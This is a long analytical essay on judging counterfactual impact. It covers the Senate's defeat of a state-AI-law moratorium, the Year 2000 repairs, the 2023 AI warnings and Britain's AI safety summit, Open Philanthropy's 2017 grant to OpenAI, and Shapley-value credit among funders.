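Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which had lobbied against the moratorium, told Nguyen that events had basically gone as Davis and Bannon described. His agreement carries some weight because his organisation could have claimed the credit. A message from Blackburn's staff, written before Bannon's call, would be better evidence if it showed whether she still intended to keep the deal.

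The timing weakens the governors' claim to credit for the vote. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas called it "a monumental win for Republican Governors", PBS reported. Blackburn's stated reason matches the governors' argument that Congress shouldn't stop states from protecting their citizens until it has passed its own laws. She had also held an online discussion with Cantwell and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington on 18 June. But the governors and attorneys general had made their case before Sunday, when Blackburn accepted the compromise anyway, so their letters alone can't explain why she changed her mind a day later.

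Axios reported that after the compromise appeared, campaign groups argued that a loophole in it would remove Tennessee's protections for children and artists. This criticism fits the timing better and may have changed Blackburn's mind, with Bannon's promise making it safer for her to break with Cruz. If she needed both, each passes the but-for test. If either would have been enough, her decision was itself overdetermined. The public evidence doesn't show which was the case.

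AI safety groups could make a strong claim, that fear of an AI catastrophe decided the vote, or a more modest one. If the strong claim is true, the senators who changed sides should have mentioned that fear, at least in private. In her public statement, Blackburn instead named children, creators and conservatives. Greene did write that she wouldn't vote "for the development of skynet", but she was in the House and had no vote in the Senate. The strong claim therefore does badly on its hoop test.

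The modest claim, that safety groups helped to organise the opposition and used whatever arguments worked, is more plausible. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, stressed children's safety and protections for artists in its statement on the vote (MacKenzie, *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*). To show that such work made a difference, a group would need evidence that it supplied something the others lacked, such as the analysis of the loophole that reached Blackburn's office.

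### Prevented or delayed?

In November 2025, House Republicans tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Trump backed it publicly this time. The attempt partly tests another of Davis's claims, that he helped defeat the moratorium by keeping Trump out of the argument. Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump in the summer and advised him to stay neutral.

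The November attempt failed even with Trump's endorsement. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). This is some evidence that an endorsement wouldn't have saved the moratorium in July either, but it is weak because the defence bill, unlike the budget bill, needed Democratic votes in the Senate.

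Nine days later, Trump signed an executive order instead. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Cruz's plan had also relied on broadband money, so Trump had revived part of it without Congress less than six months after the Senate vote.

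The order has not stopped states from regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly doing so. But Colorado replaced its AI law in May, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were challenging it in court. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The timing is consistent with federal pressure having worked, but it doesn't show that Colorado would otherwise have kept the old law.

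Recent bills are narrower than the moratorium, which would have blocked state laws without replacing them. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Safety groups still objected. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling.

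In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the House sent it to committees the day it was introduced. In November Trahan proposed amending it to let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. According to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which makes a return to the 2025 version unlikely for now.

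The Senate either prevented or delayed an override of state AI laws, depending, as with RLHF, on how one describes the outcome. It seems to have prevented a five-year pause on state AI laws that would have started in 2025 with no federal rules to replace them. If the outcome is any federal law that overrides some state AI laws, the Senate has delayed it by at least 17 months, and such a law may never pass. The 99–1 vote may have contributed to the milder terms of the recent bills, but so may the 2026 elections or the need for Democratic support.

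Even a delay was valuable, because passage of the moratorium would have been harder to reverse than its defeat. Supporters could try again after losing, but if they had won, opponents would probably have needed 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature to undo it. Repeated attempts make a single defeat less reassuring, though. If each of five attempts had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 67%.

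The amended bill also had to return to the House, where Greene had threatened to vote against it if it still contained the moratorium. The House passed the final bill 218–214. If one Republican had switched to no, it would still have passed 217–215, so opponents would have needed a second switch to block it.

States could also have refused the new money. By Obsolete's reading of the text shortly before the compromise, they would then have kept both their AI laws and their existing broadband funds. Obsolete expected the offer to tempt poorer, more rural states most. Montana's share of the broadband programme was worth 22% of its state budget, while New York's was worth 0.3%. New York, and probably California, could therefore have passed their frontier AI laws even if the moratorium had survived. The Senate vote may have made more difference to laws on deepfakes and children's safety in states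 that could not easily refuse the money.

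## Warnings before any disaster: the Year 2000 problem and the AI statements of 2023

A warning about a disaster that has never happened makes a difference only if people act on it and their actions change the outcome. In the late 1990s, warnings that computers would mishandle the year 2000 led governments and companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. People still argue about whether the repairs prevented much. In 2023 researchers and company leaders warned about AI, and within months the British government had held a summit on AI safety and founded an institute to test AI models. It is too early to say what harm those steps prevented, but we can use their dates to help judge whether the warnings led to them.

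### Two digits for the year

In the early 1960s, memory for one large IBM computer cost about $1 per byte, as the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem explained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Programmers saved space by storing 1965 as 65. In 2000, a program working out the age of someone born in 1965 would calculate 0 − 65 and get −65 instead of 35. It would also sort records from 2000 before those from 1999.

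Some Year 2000 errors appeared years early, and Martyn Thomas, who led the accounting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, collected examples for the lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). In 1992 a 104-year-old American was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because a computer had recorded her year of birth as 88. Engineers worried that many systems might fail at the same moment. A spare controller running the same software would fail along with the main one, so ordinary backups offered little protection.

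Specialists already knew about the fault. The New York Stock Exchange had finished a seven-year repair project by the end of 1996. In a British survey from May 1995, 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, but only 15% of senior managers were. The public warnings mostly had to reach the senior managers, who controlled the money.

The repairs cost about $100 billion in the United States, by the Commerce Department's estimate, and perhaps $300–500 billion worldwide, though Thomas cautions that the evidence for the global figure is poor. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee's final report, counted hundreds of computer problems but no serious disruption. Bus ticket machines jammed in Australia, and a video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 because its computer treated a film as 100 years overdue. In the worst British case, which took longer to notice, a hospital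 computer system miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

### Those who did little

The economist John Quiggin treated the uneven preparations for the Year 2000 problem as a *natural experiment*, a comparison in which circumstances, rather than a researcher, determine who receives a treatment. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he argued that most of the money spent specifically on the problem had been wasted, because those who had spent little did almost as well.

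Italy was the usual example of a country that had done little to prepare. Its official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and the body's head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Many small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries had also done little, but few of them had any trouble when they reopened in January 2000.

This was a fair test, because supporters of the repairs had predicted a different result. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a British body that promoted the repairs, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some countries. If unprepared countries were in that much danger, some should have suffered badly.

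Quiggin concluded that most organisations should have adopted "fix on failure", repairing faults as they appeared. He made an exception for critical systems that had to run continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation computer.

Italy did make some effort, though. Thomas quotes figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, which put 1999 spending at $34 billion in the United States and $2.5 billion in Italy. That is about $195 per telephone line in the United States and $97 in Italy, using telephone lines as a rough proxy for how many digital systems a country had. By this measure, Italy spent half as much as the United States, despite being famous for ignoring the problem. Comparing the two countries therefore means comparing a large effort with a smaller one aimed mainly at critical systems.

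Italy was also less computerised, so it may have had less to go wrong. Quiggin answers that it still had computers everywhere, and that by the standard account the places with the oldest software should have had the worst trouble. Failures may also have been under-reported. The Senate committee noticed that 32 countries had reported no incidents to an international monitoring website, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said that many people abroad "were simply embarrassed", according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Embarrassed officials could hide a faulty payroll but hardly a national blackout, so under-reporting can't explain why the predicted disasters did not occur.

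### Borrowed repairs

Thomas thinks everyone else rescued the late starters. Suppliers corrected their products for all their customers, including those who had never asked. Repairing a line of a business program cost $1–2 in 1996, and people expected the price to rise above $4 as programmers grew scarce. It fell to a few cents instead, because early starters had paid for the development of automatic repair tools. The Senate committee added that multinational companies had repaired their own sites abroad and pushed their host countries to prepare.

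Quiggin answers that if the danger lay in vast numbers of devices that each needed a separate check, one country's repairs should not have helped another much. He adds that if borrowing other countries' repairs worked so well for Italy, perhaps Australia should have done the same.

The second point is a good one for Australia, which was small enough to wait for other people's tools. It doesn't work as advice for everyone, because somebody had to develop the tools first. Borrowing also makes the natural experiment understate what the repairs achieved. Suppose that without repairs anywhere, two similar countries would each have had 1,000 serious failures. One repairs everything and has 10 failures. Its suppliers send the same corrections to the other country, which has 40. Comparing the two countries suggests that the repairs prevented 30 failures, when they prevented 1,950.

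### Repairs after the fact

Many organisations that had not prepared fixed problems quickly as they arose. Some kept extra staff on duty over the new year or switched to manual operation. Others set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem. In surveys before the date change, more than 70% of American companies said they had already had Year 2000 failures, and the public had heard of almost none of them. Quiggin takes this as support for fixing systems only when they fail, and it does support that approach for most office software.

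But fixing on failure requires someone to notice the failure. The hospital system kept producing results that looked normal, and nobody found the fault until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual number of babies had Down's syndrome. Fixing on failure also requires enough programmers. It worked for small firms in January 2000 partly because the large ones had already finished. If every firm had waited, they would all have needed the same programmers in the same week.

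### Turning the clock forward

The best evidence that the repairs mattered comes from tests in which engineers set a system's clock to the end of 1999. Like the researchers who removed parts of GPT-2, they could directly observe what would happen without the repairs.

In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at a car plant forward to 2000 as a test. The security system shut down and let nobody in or out, and the time clocks used for paying staff stopped working. In 1998 a Swedish utility ran the same test on the computers of a nuclear reactor, expecting nothing unusual, and the reactor shut down. Thomas also reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. The US Coast Guard found faults that would have made ships lose steering control. BP's exploration business told its consultants that one error on its oil platforms had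 justified the whole repair programme.

These were real faults, and some were dangerous, but finding them didn't necessarily prevent a disaster. A reactor that shuts down when its computers malfunction is working as designed. Thomas lists reports of 15 reactors that shut down around the new year anyway, and none caused a catastrophe. The missile fault would have mattered only if someone had attacked before the army noticed it.

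The tests also showed that some fears were far too great. Much of the alarm concerned *embedded chips*, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory machines. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of them would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, test results suggested 0.001%, or 10 in a million. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three had problems. Those problems mattered because Kraft would have had to destroy any food it could not prove was properly cooked. Most of the controllers needed no repair, but Kraft had to test them to find that out.

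### The last dollar and the first

Quiggin's comparison is evidence about the last part of the spending. It shows what the well-prepared gained by doing more than Italy or a typical small business. It can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, because no country lived through that. Here is an invented example of how the two can differ:

| Spending | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
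| First $20 billion, on critical systems | $300 billion |
| Next $30 billion, on large firms' ordinary systems | $30 billion |
| Last $50 billion, on everything else | $5 billion |

The whole programme costs $100 billion and prevents $335 billion of harm, so it is an excellent investment. Yet $50 billion of that spending prevents only $5 billion of harm. A country that stopped after the first $20 billion would look almost as safe as one that spent the full $100 billion, and an observer who compared them might conclude that the whole programme was a waste.

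Nobody knows the real costs or benefits of the Year 2000 repairs. Quiggin complained that Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion but produced only a 17-page report that made no attempt to weigh costs against benefits. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* found that no government, company or university had studied the question since the Senate committee. The costs are uncertain because some of the money paid for new computers that firms would have bought a year or two later.

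The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, and Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed vigorous repair. The evidence supports both points. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, went much further when he said, shortly after the date change, that if people had stopped work two years earlier, "the world as we knew it would end". Countries that started late and spent less had only mild problems, which counts against his claim, although they had borrowed some of the later work.

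### Two warnings about AI

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

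The letter fails the but-for test on the one thing its signatories asked for, because no pause happened. No leading laboratory announced one, and Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, apparently for its own reasons. Even if OpenAI had produced nothing larger by September, that would not have shown that it had heeded the letter.

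On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the second warning, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The signatories asked for no particular policy, so the statement's effect is harder to trace. The clearest candidate for an effect is what the British government did next.

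| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 13 March 2023 | The UK announces a taskforce on large AI models |
| 22 March | Open letter calling for a pause |
| 29 March | A UK policy paper proposes to rely on existing regulators |
| 24 April | The taskforce receives £100 million |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
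| 30 May | Statement on extinction risk |
| 7 June | The UK announces a summit on AI safety |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

### What moved the British government?

The UK announced the summit eight days after the extinction statement, and news reports linked the two. City AM's *Sunak in DC* mentioned the statement as background to the announcement. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) recalled that policymakers had been "in a state of panic" that June. Sunak responded publicly to the statement within a day or so and quoted it in the October speech that announced the institute. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, noted that in this speech he raised the possibility of a superintelligence causing human extinction but said there was no cause for alarm yet.

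This is good evidence that the statement reached Sunak and supplied some of his language. It doesn't show whether he would have acted without the statement, because several other causes were also pushing him to act.

In *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman give ChatGPT the largest role. They write that its arrival spurred concern that the government's light approach was not enough. ChatGPT doesn't seem to have been enough by itself to change the policy, since the government published a paper four months later that still proposed relying on existing regulators. But officials had been preparing that paper since before ChatGPT existed, so it may reflect older thinking.

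Company leaders had also met Sunak on 24 May to discuss how to make AI development safe, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks, six days before the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. Ritchie and colleagues report that company chiefs also urged Britain to hold a summit. When Sunak responded to the extinction statement, he pointed out that he had already raised the subject with the companies and other G7 leaders. This suggests that he was already acting on AI risk before 30 May.

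However, the meeting and the statement were not separate causes, because the three executives who met Sunak all signed the statement the following week. Without the statement, there would have been one less headline and no list of several hundred signatures, but Sunak would still have met three of the best-placed signatories. Removing the whole campaign to warn about extreme risks would probably change much more.

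National ambition also influenced Britain's decision to hold a summit. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had proposed holding a global summit on AI ethics in London by the end of 2019. Ministers had spent years looking for a leading role for Britain in AI after Brexit. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* suggested that Sunak was also thinking of his legacy. The statement of 30 May reached governments everywhere, but only Britain called a summit the following week. The statement was therefore not enough to produce a summit without something particular to Britain, though it may still have been necessary there.

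The institute has an even weaker connection to the statement, because it grew out of the taskforce, which the government had announced and funded before 30 May. The taskforce's purpose changed afterwards. In April ministers had talked about building and adopting AI in Britain as well as safety, but by late June the taskforce had a new chairman, Ian Hogarth, and the job of leading safety research ahead of the summit.

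On the public evidence, the extinction statement probably affected the timing and emphasis of British policy more than whether Britain acted. A dated note from Downing Street could change that judgement. If officials had drafted plans for a summit by mid-May, the statement at most helped win support for them. A first mention of a summit on 31 May would be much stronger evidence that the statement prompted it. This is the kind of process tracing used on the Senate vote, and it may have to wait until the government releases its files.

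A further question is what the summit and the institute changed. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* describes the Bletchley Declaration, in which the attending countries, including the United States and China, recognised the risks of advanced AI and the need to work together on them. Britain still had no law governing the development of the most advanced models when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in July 2025.

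### How a successful warning destroys its own evidence

A warning is usually a conditional forecast, that something bad will happen unless people act. If they act, the condition no longer holds, and nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. Suppose that before 2000 an observer thought it 50% likely that the date fault was a serious danger. If it was, an unprepared country had a 90% chance of serious disruption and a well-prepared one had a 5% chance. If it wasn't, nobody would suffer. Here is what the observer should believe after a quiet January:

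| Who had a quiet January | Probability that the danger was real |
|---|---|
| A well-prepared country | 49% |
| An unprepared country | 9% |

A quiet result in the prepared country barely moves the estimate from 50%. If worse repairs had left that country with a 50% chance of disruption, the same quiet January would have lowered the estimate to 33%. The better people respond to a warning, the less they can learn from the result. The unprepared countries are therefore especially important evidence, despite their faults as a comparison group.

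Sometimes, by luck, there is evidence of what would have happened without a warning. At the end of 1996, a leap year, control software at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366, could not handle the result of zero, and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania used the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time and took manual control. Nobody doubts that this warning was right or that it saved the second plant, because the same software had already failed at the first plant, which had no warning.

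Without such luck, people have to record their forecasts in advance. The most useful forecasts give two numbers, one for what will happen if people act and one for what will happen if they don't. For example, an engineer might have written in 1998 that 40 out of 100 payroll systems of a certain type would fail if left alone, and 2 would fail after repair. People can check the first number against the few systems that somebody will always leave alone, and against unrepaired copies of the rest with their clocks turned forward.

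Forecasts with dates can also expose a mistake early. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, when many organisations' financial year 2000 began. Quiggin pointed out that no critical system had failed that year and concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because if failures occur at random, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing none when three are expected. By Gartner's estimate, three expected failures in 1999 would imply five or six more from 2000 onwards. That is still far short of the collapse of civilisation, and anyone could have calculated it before 2000 began.

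The 2023 warnings lacked this kind of detail. The extinction statement has no date, no probability and no description of what should happen before extinction. Extinction can't serve as a test, since nobody would be left to score the forecast. The statement's signatories could have added earlier signs, such as how likely an AI system was to escape its developer's control by 2026, with and without government testing. The institute can keep a record like the clock tests by noting which dangerous faults it found before a model's release and which of them the developer had missed.

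Public warnings are a poor substitute for such records, because people shape them to get results. Umpleby describes the manager of a large repair project in Britain who privately expected the effects to be small but did not tell senior managers, for fear of losing their support. Quiggin adds that anyone who argued for doing less would have been blamed for a failure, while those who argued for doing everything could credit the repairs if nothing serious went wrong. Private forecasts, dated and opened later, would remove some of this pressure. Quiggin also recommends officially appointing someone to argue against the consensus, as the Catholic Church once did when it considered making someone a saint.

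*Near misses*, in which something almost causes a disaster, are the other kind of evidence worth recording. Thomas calls the whole Year 2000 problem a near miss. The record should include what went wrong, what stopped it, and what other protection remained. The Swedish reactor test, for instance, revealed a fault, but the reactor's automatic shutdown was still working. A fault that gets past every safeguard and stops by chance is much stronger evidence of danger. People should write these details down before they know the outcome, because knowing it changes how likely it seems to have been.

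### Judging what nearly happened

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four results had been. Readers who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance and a Gurkha victory 21%. Those told that the British had won gave that result 57%, and those told that the Gurkhas had won gave that result 38%. Knowing the result made it seem more likely in retrospect, so after a quiet January 2000 people would have found it hard to remember how uncertain things had looked in 1998.

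Prior beliefs add a second bias. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow asked professional observers of world politics about moments when history might have gone differently. Observers who held firmly to a general theory and disliked leaving questions open were more likely to reject the idea that an outcome they had already explained could easily have been different. For example, someone who believes that nuclear weapons reliably deter war will tend to deny that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly led to war.

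People are more willing to call an event a near miss when doing so protects their own forecasts. In separate work, Tetlock returned to experts once their predictions could be checked. Those who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power were especially likely to say that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had almost succeeded, which let them claim they had been "almost right". Experts whose forecasts came true rarely volunteered that they had been almost wrong. A person who warned of a disaster that never came has the same motive to describe it as a near miss.

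Tetlock and Lebow found a drawback to the obvious remedy, which is to make people imagine the alternatives in detail. They asked experts on the missile crisis to estimate how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent one had been on each day. Half of the experts judged all the violent endings together. The other half first divided these endings into six kinds, by how far the fighting spread, how many people died and whether anyone used nuclear weapons, and judged each kind separately.

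The chances of peace and violence should add up to 100%. The first group's totals were only slightly higher, but the second group's were well over 100% because each violent ending seemed plausible once the experts looked at it closely. Suppose an expert gives peace a 70% chance and all the violent endings together 30%. If the expert then considers six violent endings separately and gives each 10%, the chance of violence rises to 60% and the total to 130%, without any new evidence.

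The same thing can happen with the Year 2000 problem. Anyone who reads about the missiles, the reactor, the oil platforms and the ships one after another will probably feel that the world had a narrow escape, while someone who thinks of it as one more software bug will not. Quiggin observed in *Y2K*, 25 years after the event, that hardly anyone on either side had changed their mind. Asking each person for the chance of what happened and the chance of everything else would at least show whose numbers add up to more than 100%.

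## A $30 million grant to OpenAI and the division of credit among funders

In March 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory just over a year old. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. Some people who worry about AI risk now blame the grant for helping speed up the race between AI companies, while others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money anyway. Unlike the signatories of the 2023 warnings about AI, Open Philanthropy explained in some detail what it hoped to achieve and what questions it would ask later.

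Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, mostly directs money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, lists the grant in *OpenAI — General Support*.

### What the grant was for

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) described the grant as the start of a partnership. Karnofsky and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy expected the money to do some good by itself, but it wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

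OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this grant. The alternative to the grant could therefore have been a smaller one for safety research with no board seat, or nothing for OpenAI and $30 million for other groups. One critic estimated that $30 million would have paid for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small alignment group, for roughly a decade at its 2017 budget.

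The grant may also have worked as an endorsement. The blogger Ben Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that if the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, such as recognition as a project that took safety seriously. In a later online discussion, one participant guessed that staff motivated by AI safety had sped up AI by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, and that the money mattered far less. The participant also thought most of them would have worked there without the grant.

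### Would OpenAI have found the money anyway?

OpenAI announced $1 billion in funding commitments when it launched in 2015, but it received much less. OpenAI (2024) put donations to the non-profit at under $45 million from Elon Musk and over $90 million from everyone else. If the second figure includes Open Philanthropy's $30 million, the grant made up about 22% of the total. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, so $10 million a year from Open Philanthropy would have covered almost a third of its expenses that year.

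Moskovitz has written that there was an "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would have failed to start up without the grant. He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised its next round of funding and created its for-profit company before 2019. Its original donors might also have given more. He hoped the grant had, if anything, slowed AI development.

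His critics replied that the grant could have mattered even if OpenAI would have existed without it. As with RLHF, the money could have changed how soon things happened. One of them compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. With $105 million, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁵, or about 65%. Another $30 million raises it to 74%. But if OpenAI really could have called on $1 billion, success was practically certain with or without the grant. Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad, because investors also back laboratories on the basis of smaller results and a good story.

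Later events suggest that the $1 billion was not a reliable backup. Musk, the largest donor, made his last quarterly gift of $5 million in May 2017, two months after the grant, according to *I did say that i would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), a set of notes from his lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI said that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, paid for salaries and operations while Musk withheld money that autumn during a dispute over control. In 2018 OpenAI tried to raise $100 million but raised just under $50 million. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* lists Good Ventures among the main donors.

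Much of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the lawsuit. Musk testified that OpenAI would not exist without him. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported Sam Altman's testimony that Musk's withdrawal had left OpenAI with very little cash. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Still, Reid Hoffman's help is good evidence that backup funding existed, since he stepped in when another donor stopped paying. The failure to reach $100 million suggests that such funding was limited.

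Other donors would therefore probably have supplied part of the money. If they would have given $20 million of the $30 million, Open Philanthropy's grant added only $10 million to OpenAI's budget, but it also left those donors with $20 million to spend on something else. An evaluator has to count both effects.

### The board seat

Another donor could have supplied the money without putting Karnofsky on the board. But his seat made a difference only if he changed what the board did. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as sharing its values, which would make that less likely. Karnofsky also had informal ways to influence OpenAI. Two of its researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with him, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Those ties didn't depend on the grant, but they didn't give him a vote on the board.

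There is little public evidence of what Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board. Moskovitz said that influence on a board is hard to establish, and that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. One forum user recalled hearing from an Open Philanthropy employee that his seat had led to improvements covered by a confidentiality agreement, but this can't be checked. Open Philanthropy had planned an in-depth review after three years, but does not seem to have published one.

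Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. The public record doesn't confirm some people's assumption that Karnofsky chose her as his successor. In November 2023 Toner and other directors removed Altman as chief executive. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) recounts that he returned five days later after employees protested. One of his conditions for returning was that the old board leave.

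If the grant led to Toner's appointment, it helped give safety-minded directors enough power to dismiss Altman, but not enough to make the dismissal last. One defender of the grant pointed out that if Altman had not returned, nobody would now call the grant's effect on governance disappointing. The 2017 decision would have been the same in either case, so what happened over five days in 2023 should not much affect whether we think it was reasonable.

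### Zero credit and double credit

The philosopher William MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. In *Doing Good Better* (2015), he measured the good a person does as the difference between what happens because of their actions and what would have happened anyway. For a donor, this difference is the counterfactual impact of their donation.

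The measure gives odd results when there are several donors. Suppose two funders, A and B, both support a project whose result is worth 100:

| | Either funder is enough | Both funders are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Result with A alone | 100 | 0 |
| Result with B alone | 100 | 0 |
| Result with both | 100 | 100 |
| Counterfactual impact of each | 0 | 100 |
| Sum of the two impacts | 0 | 200 |

If either grant alone would have been enough, each funder gets zero credit for a result worth 100. If both were needed, each can truthfully say that the whole result depended on its grant, and someone who adds up the two funders' annual reports will count the result twice.

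### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the total in 1953. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, and note how much the result improves when each one arrives. A contributor's *Shapley value* is the average of that improvement over every possible order of arrival. For contributor i, it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

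Here n is the number of contributors, S is a group that leaves out i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the value the group could produce by itself. The sum runs over all such groups, including the empty one. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is the value i adds by joining them.

With two funders there are only two orders, so A's value is

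½ × [v(A) − v(nobody)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

- Either funder is enough: ½ × (100 − 0) + ½ × (100 − 100) = 50
- Both funders are needed: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (100 − 0) = 50

B gets 50 in each case too, so the credit always adds up to 100.

Sempere, in *Shapley values*, argues that effective altruists should use this measure instead of counterfactual impact. The Shapley value is the only measure with all of these properties:

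- The credit adds up to the total.
- Contributors who play identical roles get equal credit.
- Someone who never adds anything gets none.
- The credit for two separate projects is the sum of the credit for each.

For example, if Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, each gets half the credit instead of none. Sempere also applies the measure to harm. If ten people each publish a copy of GPT-2, and the first copy does all the damage, each is responsible for a tenth of it.

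Sempere argues that the Shapley value can also lead to better decisions. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly pay for a $2,000 project worth 15, or each can pay for a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If they fund the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, which looks better than the 10 each would have from a separate project. But the joint project produces only 15 in total, while the separate ones produce 20. The Shapley value gives each funder 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so it favours the better plan.

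David Manheim, who imagined the world without early safety advocates, made a related argument in 2023. He worried that funders who count only their counterfactual impact will treat other donors as rivals, for instance by waiting for someone else to pay. His main example was the Covid-19 vaccines. Several worked, so in hindsight each seems to have had little counterfactual impact. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5%, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. Under the Shapley value, each team would get credit for a third of the 87.5%, or about 29%.

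### Dividing credit and choosing grants

Manheim's example shows how both measures can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a vaccine is worth 100 and each team costs 20:

| Teams funded | Chance of a vaccine | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 |
| 2 | 75% | 35 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 27.5 |

It is best to fund two of the three teams. If each team's funder assumes that the other two will go ahead, it will calculate a benefit of 12.5, less than the cost of 20, and nobody will fund anything. If each uses the Shapley value, it will calculate a benefit of 29, and all three will go ahead.

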